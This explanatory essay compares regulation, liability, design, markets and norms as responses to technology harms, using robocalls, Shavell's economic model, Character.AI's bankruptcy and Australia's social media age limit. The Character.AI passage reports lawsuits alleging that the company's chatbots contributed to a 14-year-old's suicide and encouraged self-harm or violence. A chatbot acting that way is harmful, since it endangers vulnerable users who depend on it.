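# When regulation is the wrong tool for harms from technology

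## Four ways to reduce a harm: law, design, markets and norms

Binding government rules are one of several ways to reduce the harm that a technology does. A manufacturer can change the product to make the harm difficult or impossible. Customers, insurers and business partners can offer a careless firm worse terms or stop dealing with it, and a profession can shame or exclude members who behave badly. Lawyers and economists have argued for decades about which response suits which problem. Regulation is the wrong tool for a harm when an available alternative would do better than even a well-drafted and well-enforced rule. People often confuse this with the problem of a weak rule, which may only need fixing because it was badly drafted, barely enforced or judged before it had time to work.

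### One harm, four responses

Unwanted phone calls are a useful first case because people have tried or proposed all four responses to them. A robocall is an automatically dialled call that plays a recorded or artificial voice. People in the United States received 4.2 billion robocalls in April 2026, about 13 per person, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026). YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026) gives a similar count for June. YouMail sells call blocking, but the Congressional Research Service also uses its index. Many of these calls are legal and even welcome, such as a school announcing a closure, but others are attempts at fraud.

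Law was the first tool used against unwanted calls. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 forbids most automated calls to mobile phones unless the person called has agreed to them. Since 2003 people have also been able to add their numbers to the National Do Not Call Registry, which most sales callers must respect. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency that runs the registry, reported more than 258 million active numbers in its *Biennial Report to Congress* (2025). Companies that can be identified and fined have good reason to obey these rules, but fraudsters who call from abroad under false numbers have very little. The Congressional Research Service notes that illegal callers rarely pay their fines. Between January 2018 and November 2023 the telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), referred nine cases to the Justice Department,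 which actively pursued collection in two.

Design can change how phone networks handle calls. Since 2021 large American carriers have had to attach a digital signature to calls on their internet-based networks, under a standard called STIR/SHAKEN. The caller's phone company vouches for the call at one of three levels. At the highest, it knows the customer and knows that the customer may use the number; at the middle level, it knows only the customer; at the lowest, it can verify neither, as with calls that arrive from another network. The recipient's phone company checks the signature and uses the level to decide whether to connect the call, label it as likely spam or block it. The signature does not show what a call is about. Older equipment also strips it from some calls, and only about 45% of call traffic is fully signed.

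A market response would make telemarketers pay the people they call. In *Marketing Privacy*, Ayres and Funk (2003) proposed letting each household set a price per minute for listening to sales pitches, which the phone company would credit to the household's bill. Anyone who wanted no calls could set an infinite price. The charge would give telemarketers a reason to call only people likely to be interested.

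Norms help least here. Carriers vet businesses that want to send bulk texts, although no FCC rule requires it. In 2015, a trade group set up the industry's system for tracing illegal calls to their source, four years before Congress wrote such a system into law. These are customs among companies that deal with each other every day, and they have little effect on a swindler whom nobody in the industry can identify.

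### Lessig's four constraints

The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig introduced this list of four in *The New Chicago School* (1998) and applied it to the internet in *The Law of the Horse* (1999). He describes law, norms, markets and design, which he calls architecture, as constraints that act on a person at the same time. Law works through the threat of punishment by the state, norms through the threat of a community's disapproval or exclusion, and markets through price. Architecture is the physical or technical make-up of the place where people act. For example, a wall blocks a snoop's view, and a password stops a stranger from logging in.

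Law and norms mostly punish people after they act, while prices and design constrain them as they act. This matters for unwanted phone calls, because a call can be blocked even when nobody can find the caller to fine them.

The four ways also depend on one another. Lessig's example is the sale of pornography to children. A shopkeeper can see that a customer is a child, so a law against selling to children is fairly easy to enforce. In 1999, a website's operator could not see its visitors. The same law and social disapproval could therefore work far worse online than in a shop, because the architecture was different.

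Law can also act through the other three. A government that wants people to smoke less can use law directly by banning smoking. It can also tax cigarettes, which works through the market, pay for advertisements that make smoking less respectable, which works through norms, or order manufacturers to cut the nicotine, which changes the product's design. Lessig thought every government must choose a mix of these constraints, and that the best mix depends on which constraint is easiest to change in the particular setting.

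This makes "non-policy" a matter of degree. Nomorobo, a private call-blocking service that reports having blocked nearly 4.1 billion calls, was one of three winners of a contest that the FTC launched in 2012, which offered a $50,000 prize and drew 798 entries. Since 2017 the agency has published a daily list of the numbers people complain about, and several blocking companies say the list has improved their filters. In September 2026 the FCC was offering free guides to the blocking tools on phones and carrier networks, according to WBAP's *Illegal Robocalls Still Hit Billions A Year* (2026). Industry developed STIR/SHAKEN, and a federal rule required carriers to adopt it. Even Ayres and Funk's price mechanism needs a legal change, though they estimated that adding about two dozen words to the FTC's draft rule would be enough.

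Some recent measures go further in using law to work through the other channels. A Senate bill would make phone companies post a $100,000 bond before carrying calls, which would give the insurers backing the bonds their own reason to vet the companies. In November 2026 the FCC voted to bar three Chinese carriers from direct access to American phone numbers, as Mack reported in *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers* (2026). That rule restricts the supply of numbers robocallers need, rather than regulating individual calls.

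### Policy, regulation and liability

Lessig uses "regulation" for all four constraints, including walls and prices. This broad usage helps show how the constraints interact, but deciding what a government should do requires narrower terms.

- **Policy** is any deliberate act of government meant to change behaviour. It includes rules, taxes, subsidies, government purchasing and court liability.
- **Regulation** is one kind of policy: binding government rules, set in advance and backed by penalties.
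- **Liability** is the duty to pay for harm after it has happened, enforced by private lawsuits.

A non-policy response is then one that needs no new act of government, whether it comes through technical design, market pressure or norms.

The distinction matters because people who argue against regulation often support some other policy. Someone who thinks further calling rules are futile may still want the FTC to run contests and publish its complaint data, and an opponent of a cigarette ban may favour a tax. Liability is the most common substitute, and economists have a formal test for when it should work better than rules set in advance. American law already lets people who receive illegal robocalls sue for money. But lawsuits, like fines, don't work against callers who can't be traced.

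### Market failure and government failure

Economists usually justify government action by pointing to a market failure, where voluntary buying and selling leaves people worse off than they could in principle be. Three kinds of market failure are common with technology.

Economists call harm to third parties a negative externality. Ayres and Funk observe that a telemarketer may find it worthwhile to disturb thirty people if the thirty-first buys. Suppose a sale earns $40, a call costs ten cents, and each of the thirty would have paid $2 to be left in peace. The firm spends $3.10 on calls and makes a profit of $36.90. The thirty lose $60 between them, but the firm bears none of that loss, so it keeps calling.

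Buyers may also be unable to judge what they are getting. Lessig asks the reader to imagine a shop where a guard writes down each customer's name and an employee follows them around, timing how long they look at each shelf. Customers would notice and could decide whether to shop there. A website can do all of this without customers knowing, so they cannot leave because of it, even if they would dislike it.

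The third kind is market power, where customers know what is wrong but have no better alternative. In 1999, for example, two companies made 90% of web browsers, which left an unhappy user little choice. But such concentration can also help a rule work. Lessig sketched a statute that would require browser makers to offer a children's mode and websites to block adult material from anyone using it. He expected it to work partly because the two firms were too prominent to hide.

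Governments also fail in recognisable ways. They may know too little. No agency could find out what payment each household would accept for an interruption, so the Do Not Call Registry offers only a yes or a no. Ayres and Funk predicted that some registered households would therefore get fewer calls than they would take if paid, while telemarketers concentrated on households that had not registered. Enforcement may be weak. During 2023, the FCC and the Justice Department collected none of the robocall penalties imposed that year, though the FTC has collected nearly $400 million since 2003. Organised interests may also shape a policy to benefit themselves. *The Nirvana Approach* (2023), a chapter published by the Fraser Institute, a market-friendly Canadian think tank, borrows an example from the economist Joseph Stiglitz, who does not oppose government intervention. Stiglitz wrote that most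 of the benefit of federal rice subsidies went to rich farmers, and that a plain cash grant would have been more efficient but would have made this embarrassingly obvious.

### Demsetz's warning

Analysts can easily stop at one of these lists, a habit the economist Harold Demsetz attacked in *Information and Efficiency* (1969). He called it the nirvana approach, in which the analyst compares an existing institution with an ideal, finds a gap, and declares the institution inefficient. Demsetz wanted analysts to compare real institutions, all of them flawed. They could still use an ideal as a yardstick if they measured every practical alternative against it.

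Demsetz was criticizing a 1962 paper in which Kenneth Arrow argued that free enterprise invests too little in invention and that government, or some other body indifferent to profit, should therefore pay for it. Demsetz found three fallacies in the paper. The first, which he called the "grass is always greener" fallacy, was that Arrow had examined the market closely and the government hardly at all. The second, the "free lunch" fallacy, was to fault the market for lacking certain contracts that shift risk between people, as if such contracts cost nothing to create. The third, the "people could be different" fallacy, was to count gaps in insurance as a defect of markets. Those gaps arise because insured people take less care, and people would be the same under any other arrangement.

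The warning applies equally to admirers of markets. The Fraser Institute chapter says that the absence of many of Arrow's contracts is "a market success", because markets eliminate whatever costs more than it is worth. Demsetz only supposed, for the sake of argument, that the contracts would cost more than they gained. Inferring this from their absence assumes that the market works well, which is the point in dispute. Cole (2013), in *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, finds the nirvana approach in Demsetz's own 1967 defence of private property, where, in Cole's view, Demsetz analysed a single institution while claiming to compare several.

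Billions of robocalls and many unpaid fines don't justify replacing the rules on phone calls with blocking apps. Spammers change numbers to get round the apps, many of the better filters charge a subscription, and some of the filtering relies on government data. Supporters of rules can make the opposite mistake, citing the thirty interrupted dinners as grounds for a ban without asking who would obey it.

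The 1991 Act required the FCC to make this comparison, and its order, *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) of 1991* (2003), weighed a national list against the alternatives. Some in the industry suggested that people buy blocking devices. Under the existing system, people asked each company separately to stop calling, but this was failing because automatic diallers often left them with a silent line and nobody to ask. A decade earlier, cost had counted against a national list, with some estimates for the first year as high as $80 million. By 2003 better computers had changed that assessment, and Congress had approved $18.1 million for the list.

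Internet calling then made it cheap to call from anywhere in the world and easy to fake the number on the display. Robocall complaints to the FTC rose from about 63,000 a month in late 2009 to more than 375,000 a month in fiscal 2017, then fell to about 92,000 in 2024 before rising to 133,000 in 2025. The agency attributes part of the fall to its own enforcement. That may be right, but call signatures and blocking tools spread during the same years, and nobody knows how many calls would have come without the rules. Complaints are also an unreliable measure of how many robocalls people receive, since they are unverified and don't come from a survey, as the FTC says in *The National Do Not Call Registry Data Book* (2025).

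### Three starting points

Because the evidence is mixed, people's conclusions depend a good deal on their initial presumptions. Some presume against rules written for a particular technology. Judge Frank Easterbrook told a conference in the 1990s that a "law of cyberspace" made no more sense than a "law of the horse", and Lessig's title is a reply to him. Others think new technologies often need their own rules, or even their own regulators. Ryan Calo has argued for a federal robotics commission, and Andrew Tutt for an agency to oversee algorithms.

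A third group would decide case by case. Crootof and Ard (2021), in *Structuring Techlaw*, think that asking whether a technology is exceptional is mostly a distraction, and want lawmakers to choose deliberately between a permissive and a precautionary stance each time. They add that a simple cost-benefit comparison can miss who has to organise to change the rules. Under a permissive stance, the people harmed by a technology have to organise to get a rule passed, whereas under a precautionary one, the firms that profit from it have to organise to get a rule loosened. A few firms with a lot at stake will usually find that easier than millions of people who each lose a little, so a rule that is too strict may be corrected sooner than one that is too lax.

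## Rules in advance or payment after harm: an economic test

A government that doubts a rule would work can rely on liability instead. Each firm then chooses its own precautions, knowing what an accident might cost it. The economist Steven Shavell worked out when the threat of liability is enough and when a rule would do better.

### Four determinants

Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984) compares liability and regulation on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue the injurer, and what each system costs to administer.

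People often know more than a regulator about the risks they create, which favours liability. A companion paper, Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), gives the example of a man who chops down a tree in his backyard and hits his neighbour's garage. No authority could know much about the danger from that particular tree. Friedrich Hayek had made a broader version of this point about economic planning in his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. Much useful knowledge concerns particular circumstances, such as which machine is standing idle. It is scattered among many people, and no central office could collect it in time to act on it. Hayek's answer was the price system, which lets people act on what they know without reporting it to anyone. Liability similarly puts a price on harm and leaves the choice of precautions to the person who knows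 the circumstances.

A tax on risky activity would also leave that choice to the firm. But the government has to set a tax before the harm happens, when it may not know how large the harm will be, whereas a court sees the damage before deciding how much the firm owes.

The regulator sometimes knows more about a risk than the people creating it. Judging whether a chemical causes cancer, for example, may take epidemiologists whom a small manufacturer does not employ. By contrast, anyone can see that driving fast past a school is dangerous, and it is fairly easy to find out how to pasteurise milk safely.

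The next two points, whether the injurer can pay and whether anyone will sue, favour regulation. A hotel fire or a burst dam can do far more damage than the owner could ever pay for. A patient with lung cancer may not know whether to blame a workplace, medical X-rays or neither, and some harms are spread so thinly that no single victim would find a lawsuit worthwhile. Illegal robocalls are both hard to trace and too minor for any one victim to sue over. Administrative cost favours liability, because courts act only when something has gone wrong, while the state pays its inspectors either way.

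Shavell thought existing law follows this pattern, leaving ordinary accidents mainly to the courts and regulating environmental and health risks more heavily. He called the match very approximate and acknowledged that interest groups also shape the outcome. The match is weak evidence for the theory, since one can usually find a reason after the fact why an activity belongs under regulation or in the courts.

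### The model

Suppose a firm spends an amount *x* on care. The probability of an accident is *p(x)*, which falls as *x* rises, and an accident does harm *h*. Society would like the firm to minimise the cost of care plus the expected harm:

*x + p(x)·h*

A firm that faces only liability minimises something slightly different:

*x + p(x)·q·min(h, y)*

Here *q* is the chance that someone sues after an accident and *y* is the value of the firm's assets. A firm that is sued pays *min(h, y)*, the smaller of the harm and its assets, because a court cannot collect more than the firm has. If victims always sue and the firm can always pay in full, the two expressions are identical and the firm takes the ideal amount of care. Otherwise, it expects to pay for only part of the harm and takes too little care.

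A regulator can avoid this problem by making firms meet a standard before they may operate. But the regulator knows only how *h* varies across the industry, not each firm's *h*, so it has to set one standard for everybody. The best it can do is require the care that would suit a firm of average risk. Safer firms then spend too much on care and more dangerous firms too little.

Regulation therefore works better when lawsuits are unlikely, when firms have few assets, or when firms are similar. Liability works better when firms differ a lot and would probably have to pay for the harm they cause.

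### A worked example

This example is the author's own, not Shavell's. Let *p(x)* = 1/(1 + *x*), so that an accident is certain if a firm spends nothing, and spending 1 halves the risk. All amounts are in thousands of dollars. Half the firms would do harm of 16 in an accident and half would do harm of 64. For now, assume they all have enough assets to pay for the harm.

Ideally, each firm adds care until another dollar of it prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. This happens at *x* = √*h* − 1, which is 3 for the safer firm and 7 for the more dangerous one. The cost of care plus expected harm is then 7 for the first and 15 for the second, and their average of 11 is the lowest any policy can achieve.

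A regulator who cannot tell the firms apart uses the average harm of 40 and requires care of √40 − 1, or about 5.32, which raises the average cost to about 11.65. Under liability, a firm behaves as if the harm were *qh* and chooses care of √(*qh*) − 1. The average cost is then 6(√*q* + 1/√*q*) − 1, which equals 11 when *q* is 1 and rises as lawsuits become less likely.

| Response | Care by safer firm | Care by more dangerous firm | Average total cost |
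|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 3 | 7 | 11 |
| One standard for both | 5.32 | 5.32 | 11.65 |
| Liability, *q* = 0.81 | 2.6 | 6.2 | 11.07 |
| Liability, *q* = 0.25 | 1 | 3 | 14 |
| Standard of 3 plus liability, *q* = 0.81 | 3 | 6.2 | 11.04 |

Liability beats the standard only if *q* is above about 0.52, so slightly more than half of all victims would have to sue.

That threshold depends on how different the firms are. If the two harms are 4 and 100 instead of 16 and 64, the ideal average cost is still 11 and the cost under liability follows the same formula. But the best single standard, about 6.21, is far too strict for one firm and too lax for the other, and the average cost under it is about 13.42. Liability costs less as long as *q* is above about 0.29.

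Limited assets can reverse the result. If every victim of the first pair of firms sues, but neither firm has more than 16 to lose, the safer firm still takes ideal care. The more dangerous firm treats its harm of 64 as if it were 16, so it cuts its care from 7 to 3, which raises its total cost from 15 to 19. The average total cost is then 13, which is worse than the 11.65 under a single standard.

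Shavell's model and this example both favor regulation in one respect, by assuming that every firm obeys the standard. An analyst who accounts for victims who never sue should account for noncompliance too. Shavell notes that imperfect enforcement would not change his analysis in any essential way, but it can change the numbers considerably. If one firm in twenty ignores the standard and spends nothing on care, the average cost of regulation in the example rises to about 13.07, and liability is the better rule whenever *q* is above about 0.31. This exaggerates the effect in most industries, where a careless firm is not certain to have an accident.

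### Using both together

A government can also set a standard and keep liability. In the worked example, a standard of 3 makes the safer firm take ideal care, and the threat of lawsuits raises the more dangerous firm's care to 6.2. At *q* = 0.81, this combination costs about 11.04, compared with 11.07 for liability alone. The gain in this example is tiny, and the expense of running two systems could easily exceed it.

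When regulation and liability are used together, the regulatory standard is lower than it would be under regulation alone. Without liability, the regulator has to set the standard high enough for dangerous firms. With liability, it can leave most of those firms to the courts and set the standard for firms that liability barely affects.

Shavell gives a larger example, in which accidents would do anywhere from $10,000 to $100,000 of harm, with every amount equally common. The best standard, used alone, requires each firm to spend $86.12 on care. Liability alone works better than this standard when firms have assets of $80,000 and victims sue 90% of the time, and also when assets are $70,000 and victims sue 65% of the time. The standard works better when assets are $60,000 and victims sue 50% of the time. When both are in force, the best standard falls to $70 in the first case and $76 in the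 second, and most firms exceed it for fear of lawsuits. In the third case, the best standard stays at $86.12 and liability adds nothing, because it would not lead any firm to exceed the standard.

He then supposes that the regulator knows about a danger that firms can only guess at, perhaps because the science is hard to explain. Each accident does an extra $0, $10,000 or $20,000 of harm, and only the regulator knows which. If the figure is $20,000, firms underestimate the danger, and the best standard alongside liability rises from $70 to $81. If it is $0, firms are already too careful, and it is best to have no standard. The regulator's knowledge therefore justifies a rule only when it shows that a risk is worse than firms believe.

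### The cost of checking

In the model so far, a firm pays whenever it causes harm and someone sues. Much accident law is more lenient and makes a firm pay only if it was negligent, meaning it did not take reasonable care. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand defined reasonable care with a formula that requires a precaution if it costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss.

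Shavell argued in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (2012) that negligence law is cheaper to enforce than an equivalent regulation. In his example, a restaurant sprinkler system costs $2,000 and cuts the long-term risk of a fire from 4% to 1%. A fire does $100,000 of harm, so the system prevents $3,000 of expected harm and is worth buying. Checking whether a restaurant has one costs $500.

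Inspecting every restaurant for sprinklers costs $500 each, while a court checks only after a fire. Restaurants know that without sprinklers they face a 4% chance of paying $100,000, or $4,000 on average, so they install them, and the risk of fire drops to 1%. If a court's check also costs $500, the expected cost of checking is 1% of that, or $5 per restaurant.

Random inspections narrow the cost gap but do not close it. If the fine is also $100,000, the inspector needs to visit only 2% of restaurants to make sprinklers worth buying, at an average cost of $10. Negligence law is still cheaper because installing sprinklers makes a court case less likely but does not change the chance of an inspection.

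Courts can therefore look at more details than inspectors can. New York City's fire code, for example, requires people to keep open flames away from decorations, but it does not appear to cover paper decorations close to a hot halogen lamp. A court could consider the lamp if the decorations caught fire. Shavell thinks obeying the rules should not protect a firm from a negligence claim, because the people who wrote them could not have thought of everything.

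The argument assumes that inspectors and courts are equally accurate and that a check costs the same for each. A trial usually costs more than an inspection, but in the first comparison negligence would still be cheaper at $5,000 a case, since 1% of that is $50. The larger weakness is that the argument assumes restaurants can pay. A restaurant with $10,000 in assets faces expected damages of $400 and will not spend $2,000 to avoid them. An inspector who visits one restaurant in five and can impose a $10,000 fine will still get the sprinklers installed, at an average inspection cost of $100 per restaurant.

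### Injurers who cannot pay

Economists call such a restaurant judgment-proof. The same problem can affect a technology company with millions of users. Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots, many of them based on celebrities or fictional characters. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company, alleging that its platform was responsible for the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Other families also sued, some alleging that the platform encouraged self-harm or violence. The company agreed to settle five cases in early 2026, according to *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a CNN report published in Egypt Independent. It filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, listing assets of $50 million to $100 million.

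Character.AI was spending far more than it earned, so it would be wrong to conclude that the lawsuits bankrupted it. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing in which the company cited high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". It also gives figures that 404 Media took from the chief executive's declaration, which show that the company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its revenue from all sources peaked at $5.3 million a month. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company had debts of more than $50 million and blamed high development costs.

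Whatever the cause, the bankruptcy limits what anyone can now collect. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company said it wanted to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, as far as the law allows. The winning bids came to just over $52 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The bid for the platform was more than $32 million, and Disney bid $20 million for certain other assets, including a licence to some of the company's intellectual property. The court had scheduled a hearing on the sales for December 7 and 8. If the court approves them on those terms, people with unsettled claims will have to share the company's remaining assets with its other creditors, apart from anything insurance pays.

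In Shavell's model the injurer's assets, *y*, are fixed, but a start-up's assets can shrink quickly. By August 2026 Character.AI was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, so each month of delay left less for a future claimant. Such a company also has less reason to worry about a lawsuit that might succeed in three years, because the company may no longer exist by then.

Liability may still have had some effect. After the lawsuits, Character.AI added pop-up messages that directed users to mental health resources, and it stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Senators were also investigating the company's safety practices, so the lawsuits may not have been the only cause. But the changes came only after families had sued over the deaths of their children.

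Governments can require firms to hold a minimum amount of assets or to buy liability insurance, so that risky firms pay for expected harm through their premiums. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that the insurance has to be compulsory because a firm has no reason to insure itself against claims it could never pay. The paper cites strong evidence from environmental law that firms with few assets behave as the theory predicts, and evidence that compulsory insurance can help. But both requirements are themselves binding rules set in advance, so a government that chooses liability to avoid regulation may still need some regulation to make liability work.

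### Mistaken courts

Inability to pay cannot explain all regulation. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2009) points out that governments often regulate large companies with plenty of money and insurance, and suggests that another reason for regulation is that courts make mistakes.

Their example is a company deciding whether to build a nuclear power plant. Some designs need extra safety equipment, while others are safe enough that the equipment would make no difference. After an accident, a court may mistake a safe design for an unsafe one and make the owner pay for leaving out equipment that would not have helped. Some owners of safe designs will therefore decide not to build. The public loses if those plants would have provided benefits that their owners could not charge for, such as cleaner air.

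A regulator can reduce this loss by classifying designs before construction and limiting the damages that owners of safe ones might have to pay. Schwartzstein and Shleifer conclude that obeying a safety rule should sometimes protect a firm completely from lawsuits and sometimes only reduce the damages, depending on how valuable the activity is and how often the regulator approves something dangerous. They think full protection might make sense for vaccines but not for aeroplanes. American law has been inconsistent. The Supreme Court held, on narrow jurisdictional grounds, that approval by the Food and Drug Administration blocks certain lawsuits over medical devices but not over drugs.

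This contradicts Shavell's view that compliance should not protect a firm. He assumes that courts judge care perfectly, so a careful firm has nothing to fear from them. Schwartzstein and Shleifer assume that courts err and that the government cannot simply subsidise valuable activities. Their case for protecting compliant firms is therefore strongest for new and useful technologies that judges and juries find hard to assess, and much weaker where a subsidy is practical or the regulator knows no more than the court.

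### What else the model leaves out

The regulator in Shavell's model wants only to minimise total costs. Real regulators may give in to the industries they oversee and set a standard that suits established firms, a problem known as capture. Courts can also be corrupted, and Schwartzstein and Shleifer mention an older argument that liability is more open to persuasion and bribery because a defendant has more reason to influence a single large judgment than a small routine penalty.

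Courts are also slow. If a firm expects to pay damages in ten years and could earn 7% a year on the money until then, the payment costs it only about half as much in today's terms. The delay weakens its incentive to prevent harm about as much as halving the chance of a lawsuit would.

The model measures harm in money, which works well for a damaged garage. Compensation cannot bring back a dead child or an extinct species, so liability for such harms is useful mainly if the threat of it prevents them. For the largest harms, such as a catastrophe caused by the misuse of AI, no company's assets would come close to covering the loss.

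Finally, somebody in the model always knows the risk, but with a new technology it may be that nobody does. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that rules written in advance cannot reliably anticipate harms from AI that appear only once people are using a system, and that legal scholars have neglected what should happen after the harm. This is a good argument for compensation but a weaker one for using liability to prevent accidents, because a firm will not take precautions against a danger it has not imagined, whatever it might have to pay. Liability can still encourage firms to look for dangers, and the rest of the industry learns of a danger from the first lawsuit over it.

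Other recent work on AI examines why victims may not sue. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) considers AI systems that give legal help, often sold by young companies with little money. People turn to these services because they lack legal expertise and can't afford to pay for it, which would also make it hard for them to sue over bad advice. Compensation funds could pay victims without a long dispute about fault, but *Acting with AI* (2026) warns that insurance alone could make firms careless. It argues that the law must still assign responsibility, based partly on whether anyone verified that an AI agent was keeping to its constraints.

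Lawmakers can directly raise the chance that a claim succeeds, because they control court fees and rules of evidence. The European Union recently revised its Product Liability Directive, partly because it is hard for people harmed by AI to prove their case. The proposed AI Liability Directive addressed the same problem, but the EU never adopted it.

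## Rules that people can get around

In the worked example of liability and regulation, a safety standard lost much of its value when one firm in twenty ignored it. Many rules about technology also depend on millions of users complying, and those users often don't need to defy a rule openly because they can get the same thing another way. Continuing a restricted activity by going around the rule is called evasion.

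### The cost of another route

When a government orders a website to turn away certain users, the site first has to recognise them, and it will miss some. Those it does turn away might give a false age, borrow a friend's account, move to a similar site that ignores the law, or use a virtual private network (VPN), which sends their traffic through another country so that they appear to be there. Each workaround has drawbacks, such as expense, effort, a worse service or risk. People who think the activity is worth the drawbacks of the best workaround will use it, and the rest will give up.

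A rule that people can get around reduces an activity by roughly the share of users it blocks, multiplied by the share of blocked users who give up. If a rule blocks 90% of users and a tenth of those give up, the activity falls by 9%. It also falls by 9% if the rule blocks only 10% of users and nine tenths of them give up. Perfect enforcement would raise the reduction to only 10% in the first case, but could raise it to as much as 90% in the second.

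The share of people who get around a rule can change, and so can the share who give up. Workarounds get easier as people teach them to each other. But teenagers mostly want to be where their friends are, so removing a whole class from an app at once may lead a larger share of them to give up than removing one pupil in ten. This makes it hard to predict the effect of strict enforcement from the effect of weak enforcement.

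### Australia's minimum age for social media

On 10 December 2025 Australia became the first country to require social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. The country's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, considered ten platforms to be covered by the law: Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. Companies can be fined up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalty.

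The law lets each platform choose how it checks ages. Parliament also restricted accounts but not viewing, so a 13-year-old may still lawfully watch YouTube without logging in, which is one of the easiest ways around the restriction.

The first independent evaluation, *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* by Barnes, Hall and colleagues, appeared in the medical journal *BMJ* in June 2026. It surveyed 436 adolescents aged 12 to 16 just before the restriction began and 408 of them again about three months later. More than 85% of those under 16 were still using at least one restricted platform, most of them through their own accounts.

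To estimate the law's effect, the researchers used a regression discontinuity design, comparing adolescents just under 16 with those just over 16. The two groups should be alike in almost everything except whether the law applies to them, so a sudden jump in social media use at the sixteenth birthday would be evidence that the law works. The researchers detected no jump in either the share of adolescents who used social media every day or the time they spent on it.

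This result is much weaker than it sounds. The researchers calculated beforehand that 450 participants would give them an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 90% daily use on one side of the age threshold and 45% on the other. Few laws have such a large effect within three months. They also assumed that participants would be spread evenly between 14 and 18, but many were 12 or 13, too far from the threshold to count. The main comparison included only 49 adolescents below 16 and 38 above. It estimated a 5-point difference in daily use, with a 95% confidence interval from a 92-point fall to an 83-point rise, which excludes almost no possible effect. Even a simple comparison of two groups would need about 290 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 70%, and a discontinuity design needs more.

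Comparing adolescents just below and just above the threshold is also difficult. Software that estimates age from a face will make most of its mistakes about people close to 16, so the comparison relies on the adolescents whose ages platforms are least able to identify. Social media use might change at 16 for other reasons too, because young Australians can start learning to drive at that age and, in most states, it is the age of consent.

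The study's simpler figures give a little more support to the law. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds but rose from 80% to 89% among those aged 16 and over, widening the gap between them from 2 points to 20. Among 12- and 13-year-olds, daily use barely changed, from 51% to 49%. The law may not have caused the widening gap, because the older group contained only 100 people and daily use already rose with age before the law. But Barnes and colleagues call the study underpowered and say it cannot rule out modest but meaningful reductions, so it should not be cited as proof that the restriction had no effect.

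### Losing an account without leaving the platform

The regulator's evaluation is larger but has no comparison group. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (July 2026), produced with Stanford University's Social Media Lab as academic partner, followed 803 children aged 10 to 15 from November–December 2025 to March–April 2026. The share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, but the share who had used such a platform in the previous four weeks, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%.

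The survey can also be used to estimate the two shares that determine a rule's effect. About 13% of all the children had an account before the restriction and none afterwards, so the restriction reached about a quarter of the original account holders. Of that 13%, 10 points were children who still used a restricted platform without an account of their own, and only 3 points, or roughly a quarter of those reached, were children who had stopped using the platforms. The children who stopped made up about 6% of the original account holders.

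These estimates are rough. Three per cent of the sample is about 24 children, and some of them may have lost interest anyway. Some of the other children may have closed their accounts voluntarily. Using a platform without an account also differs from using it with one. One child surveyed described viewing as a guest as "limited", and a child who cannot post or receive messages from strangers may be safer even if they still watch videos.

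The figures for individual platforms fit the idea that the cost of the alternative matters.

| Platform | Had an account, before and after | Used it in the past four weeks, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 33.2% → 23.3% | 78.0% → 73.6% |
| TikTok | 28.2% → 21.7% | 35.8% → 34.6% |
| Snapchat | 28.6% → 23.3% | 31.5% → 27.9% |
| Instagram | 21.6% → 19.3% | 26.4% → 25.5% |
| Facebook | 12.4% → 11.2% | 17.3% → 17.2% |

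Account holding fell significantly on YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat, but use fell significantly only on Snapchat. Snapchat is mainly a messaging service, and people can do little on it without an account. On TikTok, where anyone can watch videos without an account, account holding fell by 6.5 points but use fell by only 1.2 points.

Some children may also have moved to other services. The share who messaged people online at least daily rose from 40.5% to 52.3%, and use of Pinterest, which eSafety did not consider restricted, rose from 16.6% to 21.8%. Use of Reddit, which was restricted, rose from 6.1% to 9.4%. There was no comparison group, so nobody can say how much of this would have happened without the law. Moving from public video feeds to chats with friends might be an improvement, depending on which harms the law was meant to prevent.

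Children's beliefs about each other changed more than their use did. The share who agreed that most children their age used social media fell from 85.1% before the restriction to 74.0% three months later, and the share who thought that children without it were missing out fell from 43.3% to 36.3%. If both shares keep falling, the platforms will become less valuable to children, and more of those who lose an account may not try to get back on.

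### Has anyone tried the rule yet?

Defenders of the restriction reply, with good evidence, that the platforms have hardly applied it. Children who still had an account after three months were asked why, and could give several reasons. The most common, given by 50.2%, was that a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 37.1% had an account that already listed them as 16 or over. Reasons that involved more effort were much less common. 12.0% had used a trick such as make-up or someone else's identity document, 10.9% had help from a parent, and 7.4% had used a VPN. Barnes and colleagues also found few VPN users. The age check that adolescents in their study reported most often was a question about how old they were, although eSafety had told platforms before the restriction began that self-declared age was not enough.

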